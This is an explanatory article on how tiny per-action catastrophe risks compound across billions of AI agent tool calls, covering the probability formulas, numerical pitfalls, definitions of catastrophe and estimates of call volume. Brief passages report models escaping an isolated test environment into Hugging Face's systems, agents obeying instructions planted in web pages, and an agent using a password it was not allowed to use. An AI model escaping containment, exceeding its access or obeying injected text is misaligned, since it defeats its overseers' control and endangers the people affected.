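# How Tiny Per-Action Risks Add Up Across Billions of AI Agent Actions

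## The chance of at least one catastrophe in many actions

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on its own by running commands, editing files, sending emails or placing orders. Each use of an outside function is a tool call, and a session, which is one continuous piece of work, usually contains many of them. Almost every tool call is harmless, but a very small share could do enormous damage. The chance that any given call does so may be one in a million, one in a billion or less. That risk is negligible for a single call but may not be for a whole population of agents. A short piece of probability theory relates the risk per call to the risk across all calls.

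AI researchers have started to apply this arithmetic to deployed models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare harmful behaviour will occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial but reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

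The calculation uses four quantities:

- The per-action probability, p, is the chance that one action causes a catastrophe.
- The exposure, N, is the number of actions that agents take in the period of interest, such as a day or a year.
- The expected number, λ (lambda), is the average number of catastrophes in the period. It equals N times p.
- The chance of at least one is the probability that one or more catastrophes happen in the period.

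### Deriving the formula

The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the chance that none happens. Calculating it this way is much easier than adding up the chances of every way a catastrophe could come about, because there are too many to list. For example, the first action could fail, or the seventh, or both the third and the ninetieth.

If an action causes a catastrophe with probability p, it passes safely with probability 1 − p. Now assume independence, meaning that whether one action fails tells you nothing about whether another does. The chance that two actions both pass safely is then (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all N do is (1 − p)^N. Every other outcome contains at least one catastrophe, so

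chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 100 independent actions each have a 1% risk of failure, the chance that all of them go well is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, which leaves a 63.4% chance of at least one failure. Adding the 100 risks gives 100%, which is too high because it counts a run of actions with two failures twice and a run with three failures three times.

For small p there is a simpler version. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on, and when p is tiny the terms after the first hardly matter. So (1 − p)^N, which equals e raised to the power N × ln(1 − p), is very nearly e^(−Np), where e is the constant 2.718. This gives

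chance of at least one ≈ 1 − e^(−Np) = 1 − e^(−λ)

The largest term the approximation leaves out is Np²/2. For a billion actions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, that term is half a billionth, far smaller than the uncertainty in any real estimate of p. The approximation depends only on the product of N and p, so it gives the same risk for a million actions at one in a million each as for a billion actions at one in a billion each.

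### Why 63%, and how the chance grows

When N equals 1/p, the expected number of catastrophes is exactly 1, but the chance of at least one is about 63% (1 − 1/e) when N is large, although many people expect certainty. Six rolls of a die give at least one six 66.5% of the time. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 63.4% for 100 actions at 1% risk each, and 63.2% for a million actions at one in a million. It stays below 100% because catastrophes are not evenly spaced. Some periods have more than one, so others must have none for the average to be one.

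The other landmarks follow from the same formula. The chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 50% when e^(−Np) = 1/2, at Np = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which takes about 0.69/p actions. It reaches 99% when e^(−Np) = 1/100, at Np ≈ 4.6, which takes about 4.6/p actions. Every additional 2.3/p actions cuts the chance of no catastrophe by a factor of about ten.

The rule for even odds also applies to ordinary failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, gives the example of an agent that gets each necessary step right 99% of the time. The chance that the whole run is correct drops below one half at 69 steps, which matches the rule (0.69 / 0.01 = 69).

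When Np is small, the chance of at least one catastrophe is close to Np itself, so doubling the number of actions nearly doubles the risk. The chance is 0.995% when Np is 0.01 and 9.5% when Np is 0.1. As Np grows, the chance rises more slowly because it cannot exceed 100%. It is 39% when Np is 0.5, 63% when Np is 1, and 86% when Np is 2.

Because of this bend, the benefit of a safety improvement depends on Np. Halving p halves the chance of a catastrophe when Np is 0.01, but only lowers it from 99.995% to 99.3% when Np is 10. A large reduction in per-action risk can therefore leave the chance for the period almost unchanged, and further reductions make a noticeable difference only once Np has fallen to around 1.

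### The example fleet

The example fleet is an invented deployment that makes 1 billion tool calls a day, in 20 million sessions of 50 calls each, with an average p of one in a billion per call. Real deployments have to measure their own volume. The table shows the fleet's risk at that p, and at values a thousand times higher and a thousand times lower.

| Per-action probability (p) | Expected number in a day | Chance of at least one in a day | Expected number in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
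|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 (one in a million) | 1,000 | practically 100% | 365,000 | practically 100% |
| 10^-9 (one in a billion) | 1 | 63% | 365 | practically 100% |
| 10^-12 (one in a trillion) | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.365 | 31% |

If each call has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, which would be excellent reliability for most software, the fleet has a 50% chance of at least one catastrophe within its first minute. At one in a billion, the chance reaches 50% after about 17 hours and passes 99% on the fifth day. At one in a trillion, it reaches 50% after 693 days and 99% after more than twelve years.

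Multiplying the last row's daily chance of 0.1% by 365 days gives 36.5%, while the true figure is 31%. The difference hardly matters for a rough plan, but this shortcut gets worse quickly. Over three years it would give about 110%, while the formula gives 67%.

### Expected number and chance of at least one

The table's two middle quantities, the expected number of catastrophes and the chance of at least one, are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal when small. At a risk of one in a trillion per call, the fleet's expected number of catastrophes in a day is 0.001, and the chance of at least one is also about 0.001, or 0.1%. At one in a billion, the expected number is 1 but the chance is 63%.

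When there are many independent actions, each very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the number of catastrophes follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k of them as λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!. With an average of one catastrophe per day (λ = 1), the probability is 37% for a day with no catastrophe, 37% for exactly one, 18% for two, and 8% for three or more. Over a year, the fleet would have about 134 days with no catastrophe and nearly 100 with more than one.

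In a footnote, Angell and colleagues imagine a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They correctly conclude that the model would produce at least one harmful output a day on average. But the footnote writes this as 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε = 1, where ε stands for p and n for N. The left-hand side is the chance of at least one harmful output, not the average number, and it is 63% when ε is exactly one in a million. The approximation is accurate only when nε is well below 1.

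Which quantity to use depends on the harm. If each event is bad but the world carries on much as before, as with a leaked customer file, the expected number of events is more useful, because ten leaks are about ten times as bad as one. If a single event would be irreversible, or would make the operator shut the fleet down, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one. The 365,000 catastrophes a year in the top row of the table assume that the fleet keeps running after each one. For a real catastrophe, that figure is better read as a sign of how soon the first one would come.

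### A computing error that returns zero

Calculating 1-(1-p)^N in a spreadsheet can give a badly wrong answer when p is very small. Computers store a limited number of digits, so subtracting p from 1 can round away some or all of p's digits.

Microsoft's *Floating-point arithmetic may give inaccurate results in Excel* gives Excel's limit as 15 significant digits. In its example, adding 1 to 0.000123456789012345 produces 1.00012345678901, which loses the last digits of the small number. When p is 10^-17, Excel stores 1 − p as 1, so it calculates 1 − (1 − p)^N as zero for every N, even 10^17, where the true chance is 63%. Excel 97 and later versions also set the result of a subtraction to zero when it is very close to zero, so a tiny but correct answer can be lost at the last step too.

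Spreadsheets use a 64-bit number format, which is precise enough to subtract the example fleet's values of p from 1 without losing them. In a 32-bit format, subtracting any p below about 3 × 10^-8 from 1 gives exactly 1, so some of the fleet's values are lost. The 32-bit format is common in machine learning, and PyTorch's *torch.get_default_dtype* lists it as the initial default of PyTorch, a widely used programming library. A programmer who calculates the fleet's daily risk in 32 bits, with p at one in a billion, gets 0% instead of the correct 63%, and nothing in the output marks the result as an error.

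The remedy is to avoid ever storing a number right next to 1. Most programming languages offer two functions for this purpose. The function log1p(x) computes the natural logarithm of 1 + x accurately when x is close to zero, and expm1(x) does the same for e^x − 1. Python's *math* documentation compares the two ways of computing e^0.00001 − 1: the plain subtraction is accurate to 11 places, and expm1 is accurate to full precision. With these functions the formula becomes

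chance of at least one = −expm1(N × log1p(−p))

cppreference's *log1p, log1pf, log1pl*, a reference page for C programmers, has the same identity for compound interest at small daily rates. A catastrophe risk is compound interest with a negative rate and the sign turned round at the end. For the example fleet, log1p(−10^-9) is −10^-9 to nine digits. Multiplying by a billion gives −1, expm1(−1) is −0.632, and reversing the sign gives 63.2%. This works in 32 bits as well.

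In a spreadsheet that lacks the two functions, 1-EXP(-N*p) avoids subtracting p from 1, which can lose precision. When Np is below about one in a hundred million, Np is more accurate than either formula. People who compare risks across many orders of magnitude often prefer the logarithm of the chance, log(1 − e^(−λ)). *Accurately Computing log(1 − exp(− |a|))* (Mächler, 2012) shows how to compute it accurately with the same two functions.

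### One car trip and a lifetime of driving

People easily accept this arithmetic but struggle to grasp it intuitively, a problem psychologists studied long before AI agents existed. In the 1970s, few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) suggested in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage* that drivers were judging the risk one trip at a time.

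They estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million trips by one person ended in a fatal accident, and that about 1 in 100,000 ended in a disabling injury. On any given day, leaving the belt off was almost sure to do no harm, and each safe trip reinforced the habit. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. Using the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, they put the lifetime chance of a fatal accident at about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury at about 33%. The expected number of disabling injuries over those 40,000 trips is 0.4, so here too the expected number is higher than the chance of at least one.

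Part of their case came from an earlier experiment in which people played a farm management game and could insure against five hazards. Each hazard had the same average loss and the same $500 premium. While 73% of the players insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, only about a third insured against a 0.2% chance of a loss that would cost them the farm.

Slovic and colleagues tested whether people would view seat belts differently if they saw the risks of driving over a lifetime instead of a single trip. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper. One group read the risks per trip, along with a statement that such small risks made seat belts unnecessary. The other group read the risks over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, along with a statement that such high risks made belts important. About 10% of the single-trip group (4 of 41) expected the information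 to change their seat belt use, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear belts more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. When everyone then saw both versions, 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the figures from the effect of the advice, because the two sets of figures came with opposite advice. It also measured intentions rather than behavior, and the researchers doubted that the change in attitude would last through years of safe trips.

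A larger follow-up supports some of that caution. Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, randomly assigned 285 people to eight groups, some of which saw or heard messages based on the lifetime odds of one in three. Of the people who received both the television and radio versions, 31% later reported wearing seat belts more often, compared with 6% of those who received no message. The radio versions alone did no better than a film about drunk driving. Observed belt use rose sharply during the study, but the researchers could not attribute the rise to any particular message. Presenting a small risk over a lifetime therefore does seem to change what people think and report about it, but the evidence that it changes what they do is weak.

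Slovic and colleagues also noticed that the motorist and the safety official were each partly right. The official was responsible for all the trips in the country, about 163 billion a year by the survey they used. At a risk of 1 in 3.5 million per trip, about 47,000 trips a year end in a fatal accident. The operator of a large fleet of agents is in the official's position, even though the people who design and test the agents mostly see them one session at a time.

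### Independence and a constant p

The lifetime figures for drivers assume that accidents are independent and that p is the same on every trip. But p is higher for a drunk driver at night than for a careful one on dry roads. It also varies across an agent's tool calls, since changing a power plant's settings is riskier than reading a calendar.

The formula still works well when actions carry different risks, provided they are independent. The chance that all of them go well is the product of their separate chances of going well, which is very nearly e raised to minus the sum of the individual probabilities of catastrophe. That sum equals N times the average p. Suppose 990 million of the example fleet's daily calls carried no risk and the other 10 million each carried a risk of one in ten million. The expected number of catastrophes would still be 1, and the chance of at least one would still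 be 63%. The average has to cover the mix of calls the fleet really makes, which can be hard to get right. Angell and colleagues found that merely rewording a query, with no attempt to trick the model, can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Independence is the assumption more likely to fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for SWE-agent, a programming system running on the older model GPT-4. Its code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after an edit had failed. Some of that gap may come from task difficulty, since hard tasks make both the first failure and later ones more likely. Whatever the cause, the failures are not independent, because one failure helps predict another.

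A more general formula doesn't assume that the actions are independent. It multiplies, for each action, the chance that it goes well given that every earlier one did, and subtracts the product from 1. This is always correct, but it requires probabilities that nobody has measured for catastrophes. The expected number of catastrophes is N times p whether or not the actions are linked, because averages add up either way. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the failures are linked. For the example fleet, where the expected number is 1 a day, that chance could in principle be anywhere from one in a billion, if all the calls always failed together, to 100%, if exactly one call failed every day.

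## Deciding what counts as a catastrophe and as one action

Two analysts can both write p = 10^-9 for the example fleet and mean different things unless they agree on how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe, what it takes for an action to have caused it, and over what period they count. They also have to agree on the unit p refers to, because the same fleet has a different risk per tool call than per session.

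### How bad the event must be

Laws and company policies offer thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe, but these differ widely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates developers of the largest AI models. It concerns the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). An earlier draft, which the committee also analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

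OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet laws of this kind, has nearly the same threshold, although it covers deaths but not injuries. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own safety policy, sets a far higher one. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting that policy in August 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical threshold. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and Anthropic handles the California thresholds in separate documents. An agent's mistake that killed 60 people would meet California's severity threshold but fall well short of the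 harms described in the two companies' own safety policies.

To see how the threshold moves p, it helps to split p into two factors:

p = (chance that an action does harm) × (chance that the harm passes the threshold, given that there is harm)

Suppose one of the example fleet's calls in 100,000 does some harm, and one harmful call in 10,000 does more than $1 billion in damage. Then p is 10^-5 × 10^-4 = 10^-9. Now raise the threshold to $100 billion while the agents behave exactly as before. If losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, p drops to 10^-11, and the fleet's chance of a catastrophe drops from 63% to 1% a day, though it is still 97% over a year. If instead losses a hundred times as large are ten times as rare, p drops only to 10^-10, and the daily chance is 9.5%.

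*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a similar split, following Kaplan and Garrick (1981) in multiplying the probability of a safety violation by its expected severity. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds a third factor, the blast radius, meaning the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach. Both products estimate average harm, which is not the same as p. A thousand $1 million losses add up to the same harm as one $1 billion loss, but only the $1 billion loss comes near the California threshold. The blast radius still matters for p, because an agent that cannot reach $1 billion worth of assets cannot easily cause a loss that large, however often it makes mistakes.

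Scores that merge likelihood and severity are even harder to turn into a probability. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) includes a rubric that grades an agent's tool calls from 0 to 3. A likely mild harm and a possible severe harm both score 1. Such a grade can help rank agents, but nobody can recover p from it.

### What counts as causing it

California's definition covers only cases where a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that floods a town because it misreads a sensor at a dam might well fall outside this definition. An analyst who cares about accidents therefore needs a broader definition than the law's,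 and will get a higher p.

Small differences in wording can change p. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the law's harm threshold and kinds of conduct as if each were enough alone. On that reading, an agent that slipped out of its user's control and hurt nobody would count as a catastrophe, and p could be many times higher. The Future of Privacy Forum also contrasts California's test, under which a model need only contribute to the harm, with the version of New York's RAISE Act then under discussion, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A stricter causal test can only remove events, so it lowers p or leaves it unchanged.

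The analyst also needs a rule for incidents with several contributing actions. If ten tool calls contribute to one blackout and the analyst counts each as causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes includes that blackout ten times. One workable rule is to assign each incident to the call that made the harm unavoidable. The California definition requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so small losses from separate incidents don't add up to a catastrophe. If each of the fleet's billion daily calls wasted $2, the loss would be $2 billion a day, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

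### Over what period

The analyst chooses both how long to count actions and how long to wait for harm after each one. The fleet's 63% risk over a day becomes practically 100% over a year. If an agent writes code with a security flaw that attackers find eight months later, an estimate of p based on one week of follow-up will miss the harm.

Each value of p also applies only to a particular model with particular tools and safeguards. If an operator replaces the model halfway through the year, that year's expected number of catastrophes is the number of calls before the change times the old p, plus the number of calls after it times the new p.

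### Tool calls, sessions and tasks

Once we have defined the catastrophe, we can state its risk per call, per session or per task. A session of 50 independent calls, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, has a total chance of 1 − (1 − 10^-9)^50, or about 50 × 10^-9, which is 5 × 10^-8. A task is a whole job that a user hands over, and it may take several sessions. The table is based on an assumed four sessions per task.

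| Unit | Number in a day | Probability per unit | Expected catastrophes in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 1 billion | 10^-9 | 1 |
| Session | 20 million | 5 × 10^-8 | 1 |
| Task | 5 million | 2 × 10^-7 | 1 |

Any unit works as long as p and N both use it. It is easy to mix units by mistake, because safety tests usually measure failures per session or task while computer logs record calls. Multiplying the session figure of 5 × 10^-8 by a billion calls gives 50 expected catastrophes a day instead of one. Multiplying the call figure by 20 million sessions gives 0.02, which lowers the estimated daily chance of a catastrophe from 63% to 2%.

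The tool call is a good unit when one call can do all the damage and its risk doesn't depend on earlier calls, but the analyst still has to decide which calls to count. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, suggests counting actions with tangible effects on the world, such as calls to outside software, and leaving out internal steps such as producing a single word. If only a tenth of the fleet's calls had such effects and these carried all the risk, N would fall to 100 million and p would rise to 10^-8, so the expected number of catastrophes would still be 1.

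A task is the unit closest to what the user cares about, but its boundaries are unclear. Several agents may share a task and pass results to one another, so Osogami proposes tracking a tree or graph of their joint actions instead of a separate sequence for each agent.

### When the risk changes during a session

The session is the better unit when risk builds up during it. An agent may gather passwords and permissions as it works, or lose track of its instructions. SWE-agent's code edits succeeded less often after a failed edit, which also suggests that the early part of a session affects the rest.

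*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* models the risk of a session by adding up the hazard, which is the chance of a harmful action at each step, over all the steps. It concludes that when the hazard is small, doubling the number of steps before a human review more than doubles the chance of harm. This holds only if the hazard rises as the session goes on. If the hazard is constant, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the chance.

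When the risk per call rises during a session, the total risk depends on session length as well as the number of calls. Suppose the risk of each call in the example fleet is proportional to its position in the session. For the average to be one in a billion over 50 calls, the first call must carry a risk of about 0.04 in a billion and the last about 2 in a billion. If the operator then runs half as many sessions, each with 100 calls, the fleet still makes a billion calls a day. But the expected number of catastrophes per day rises from 1 to about 2, and the chance of at least one rises from 63% to 86%. An analyst who kept using the old average risk per call would miss this increase.

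There is little direct evidence on how the hazard changes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that longer sequences of reasoning and actions consistently made models' errors more incoherent, meaning more erratic and less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That finding is about the kind of error, not its frequency, so it doesn't show that p rises with length.

Osogami would deal with this uncertainty by limiting how many actions an agent takes without human involvement. In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of T actions once there was good evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. The risk of the longer sequence is the risk of the shorter one plus the hazard at the last step, which tests of shorter sequences don't measure. The proposal therefore depends on the hazard not jumping suddenly.

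### When harm needs a chain of actions

Many imaginable catastrophes need several things to go wrong in order. The chance of the whole chain is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(chain) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose one session in 100 comes across a password for a system that the agent isn't supposed to use. One in 100 of those sessions uses the password, and one in 2,000 of the sessions that use it does damage above the threshold. The chance of such damage per session is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/2,000, or 5 × 10^-8, the same as in the example fleet.

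The probability used for each later step must be its probability given that the earlier steps happened. Among all sessions, only one in 10,000 uses a stray password and only 5 in 100 million end in catastrophe. Multiplying these overall frequencies by the frequency of the first step would give 5 × 10^-14, a million times too low, because the later frequencies already account for the earlier steps.

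The result also depends on what happens after a failed step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous task as k milestones that an agent must pass in order, with the same small chance q of passing on each attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within B attempts is about B × q^k. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bq)^k / k!, which can be far larger. Both approximations hold when q and the resulting chance are small.

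Suppose a catastrophe in the example fleet takes three steps, and each of a session's 50 calls has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the next step. If a failed attempt wipes out all progress, the chance of a catastrophe per session is 4.8 × 10^-8, and the fleet has about one a day. If progress survives, the chance per session is 1.9 × 10^-5, and the fleet has about 380 a day. An agent that stores passwords or partly finished work between attempts is closer to the second case.

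The milestone model counts attempts at individual milestones, so a trial that fails at the third milestone uses three attempts, and a limit of 50 attempts can allow far fewer than 50 full trials. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that multiplying separately measured probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose a hidden condition holds in a fraction r of all runs, and every step succeeds when it holds and fails otherwise. Tested from a fresh start, each of two steps succeeds with probability r, so multiplying gives r² for both, but the true probability that both succeed in the same run is r. If r is one in a thousand, the product is one in a million, which is a thousand times too low.

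### Actions with different risks

Actions differ in risk even when they aren't part of a chain. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can connect to, separates perception tools, which do things like read and search, from action tools, which change something. It traces several past incidents to agents that could take irreversible actions such as sending emails, running code and modifying databases.

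The analyst can estimate p for each type of call, multiply it by the number of calls of that type and add up the results. Here is one invented way of dividing the example fleet's calls that keeps the average at one in a billion:

| Type of call | Calls in a day | Probability per call | Expected catastrophes in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | 800 million | 10^-10 | 0.08 |
| Changes that people can undo | 190 million | 10^-9 | 0.19 |
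| Irreversible actions | 10 million | 7.3 × 10^-8 | 0.73 |
| All calls | 1 billion | 10^-9 on average | 1 |

Irreversible actions make up 1% of these calls and 73% of the risk, though the true share in real deployments would have to be measured. Halving the risk of the irreversible calls would lower the fleet's daily chance of a catastrophe from 63% to 47%, while making all the reading and searching safe would lower it only to 60%. If another 10 million reading calls were replaced by irreversible ones, the daily chance would rise to 82%, even though the total number of calls stayed the same.

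When the actions are independent, a known spread of risks never gives a lower chance of at least one catastrophe than the same average spread evenly. The proof takes a few lines. Let the individual probabilities be p1, p2 and so on up to pN, with average p. The chance that nothing goes wrong is

(1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pN)

The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the product of N non-negative numbers is at most their average raised to the power N. The average of the factors here is 1 − p, so their product is at most (1 − p)^N. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

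chance of at least one ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^N

The two sides are equal only when every action has the same probability of failure. For example, if two actions average 50%, the chance of at least one failure is 75% when both are at 50%, 91% when one is at 90% and the other at 10%, and 100% when one is certain to fail.

For the fleet in the table, the effect is far too small to notice because no single call carries much risk. It matters when a few calls carry a lot. If one call a day had a 50% chance of catastrophe and all the others together added an expected 0.5 catastrophes, the expected daily number would still be 1, but the chance of at least one that day would be 70%. The result covers only known differences between independent actions. For the same expected number, a p that is uncertain, or that varies for all actions together, lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe.

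### Could most actions have no risk at all?

The probability of catastrophe per call, p, is an average over all calls, so multiplying a tiny p by a billion calls is meaningful even if the vast majority of those calls have a probability of exactly zero. In the earlier case, 990 million of the fleet's daily calls carried no risk, and the expected number of catastrophes was still 1. It is an error, however, to estimate p from dangerous calls alone and then multiply it by the number of all calls.

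It is also hard to be sure a call's risk is exactly zero. Reading a web page can be risky because the page may contain planted instructions that the agent then follows. Even the safest grade in the rubric from *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* describes calls with "almost 0 probability" of a risky outcome.

A more interesting version of the objection is that a clumsy agent can't cause a catastrophe, and an agent skilled enough to cause one is too skilled to do it by accident. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports the first half with a proof that simple or random behaviour is safe under certain conditions. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a code change accepted, let alone do serious damage.

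But their argument goes against the second half. They show that, under the same conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, because people cannot specify the goal precisely enough. In the grid example, a highly capable agent whose reward depends on the number of outages and on simulation tests can cause a blackout by pursuing the wrong objective. Nobody intended the blackout, so it is an accident for the operator, however skilfully the agent caused it.

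Highly capable models can cause unintended harm. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, such models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the actions were unintended and happened because the models were trying to solve the cybersecurity tests they had been given. The incident is little evidence of the size of p in ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for the tests and the breach did not reach the catastrophe thresholds above.

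*The Hot Mess of AI* found that smarter models were not consistently more coherent, and it predicts that advanced AI systems on complex tasks will fail more through inconsistent behavior than through pursuit of a stable goal. Such erratic failures would be closer to independent, as the basic formula assumes. But every copy of a model would share a wrong objective, so many copies might fail together. The competence objection is therefore a better argument against assuming independence than against assuming that p is above zero.

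### People also take billions of actions a day

The other objection is that the same reasoning gives a false result when applied to people. If 8 billion people each take 100 actions a day that could matter to someone else, they take 800 billion such actions a day. If each action had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, people would cause an average of 800 catastrophes a day, which they plainly don't.

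The same arithmetic applies to people, so their p must be much lower than one in a billion. Suppose individual human actions cause ten catastrophes a year. Then p is about 3.4 × 10^-14 per action. If the example fleet's tool calls were that safe, the fleet would cause one catastrophe about every 80 years on average. The objection is therefore a fair reminder that a large N alone doesn't make a catastrophe likely, and that the fleet's one-in-a-billion risk is an assumption rather than a finding about agents.

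The comparison depends heavily on what counts as one action, though. Counting 10,000 small actions per person per day instead of 100 would make the human p a hundred times lower and lengthen the fleet's wait to about 8,000 years. Counting ten tasks a day would shorten it to 8 years. A fair comparison uses the same piece of work for the person and the agent.

The human record also may not carry over to agents. Osogami argues that people can often correct mistakes before they escalate because human speed and scale are limited, although rare exceptions have led to disasters such as world wars. Agents can act much faster and on a larger scale. *How are AI agents used?* adds that when agents replace people, their actions are often more correlated because of similar training, and exclude human participation. However, an operator can log every call an agent makes and correct a flaw in every copy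 at once, which no employer can do with people.

When agents take over work that people would otherwise have done, the people's mistakes disappear too. The expected number of catastrophes then changes by N times the difference between the agent's p and the human's p for the same work, and it falls if the agent is safer.

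## Counting the actions

The example fleet's volume is invented, but the operator of a real fleet can get N from its own logs if they record every call. Someone who wants N for all of a provider's customers, or for the whole world, has no such log, and nobody publishes a total. But AI companies publish how much text their models process and how many people use their agents, and an analyst can use either figure to roughly estimate the number of calls.

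### From tokens to calls

A token is the basic unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, counts 380 words a minute over an eight-hour day as about 240,000 tokens, or about three quarters of an English word per token.

The newest large figure from a company itself comes from Alphabet, Google's parent. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that in late October 2026 Alphabet's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through their APIs, the interfaces that let customers' software use a model directly. A day has 1,440 minutes, so that is about 46 trillion tokens a day. The conversion to calls is

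N = (tokens a day) × (share that is agent work) / (tokens per call)

If all 46 trillion tokens were agent work and each tool call used 10,000 to 100,000 of them, Google's API customers would make roughly 0.5 to 5 billion calls a day. The actual share of agent work and the number of tokens per call are both unknown, and together they affect this estimate far more than any error in the 32 billion figure.

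### Why one call uses so many tokens

A tool call is usually short, and a command to run a test might take 50 tokens. But before each call, the model typically processes the whole session so far, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier calls, so most of the tokens it processes come from rereading.

Suppose one of the example fleet's sessions starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each call adds 1,000 tokens, counting both the command and the result. The model reads 10,000 tokens before the first call, 11,000 before the second and 59,000 before the fiftieth. Over the session it reads 1.725 million tokens, an average of 34,500 per call, although the session contains only 60,000 distinct tokens. At that rate the fleet's billion calls would use 34.5 trillion tokens a day, about three quarters of Google's API traffic. The fleet's token use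 is therefore closer to that of a large provider's whole customer base than to that of one company's deployment.

Tokens per call also depend on the length of the session. With 100 calls instead of 50, the same assumptions give 59,500 tokens per call. A model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, limits this number. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that OpenAI cut the window of Codex, its agent for coding and other work, from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 in July 2026 after a surge in use. If every call on Google's API filled a 272,000-token window, there would still be about 170 million calls a day.

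The estimate depends even more on what the provider counts. Providers can store the text a model has already processed and reuse it on the next call. If a published total left out this stored text, the session above would count as about 1,200 tokens per call, and 46 trillion tokens would mean 38 billion calls. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Spread over 50 calls, that is 2,000 to 20,000 tokens per call, as expected if the count leaves out most of the rereading. The range of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per call fits totals that include it.

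### How much of the traffic is agent work

Much API traffic doesn't come from agents. Companies also use models to translate documents, sort reviews and answer customers' questions, often without tool calls.

The best available clue to the share of tokens that comes from agent work is from OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares Codex with ChatGPT, which people mostly use for conversation. By June 2026, Codex produced 63.3% of the two products' combined output tokens for business customers and 16.5% for people on personal plans. The table applies these two shares to Google's 46 trillion tokens and also shows the extreme case in which all of them come from agent work.

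| Share that is agent work | Calls a day at 10,000 tokens per call | At 35,000 | At 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 billion | 1.3 billion | 460 million |
| 63.3% | 2.9 billion | 830 million | 290 million |
| 16.5% | 760 million | 220 million | 76 million |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. If p is one in a billion per call, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a day is 99% with the highest estimate (top left of the table) and 7% with the lowest (bottom right). Over a month, even the lowest estimate gives a chance of about 90%.

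The OpenAI shares only roughly fit Google's customers. They cover only output tokens, and agents reread so much text that their share of all tokens processed is probably higher. But not everything Codex does is an action. A turn is one user request and everything the model does in response. Johnston and colleagues found that in the week before June 11, 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. They call tool use an imperfect proxy for agency because some tool calls belong to simple conversations.

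### Other providers

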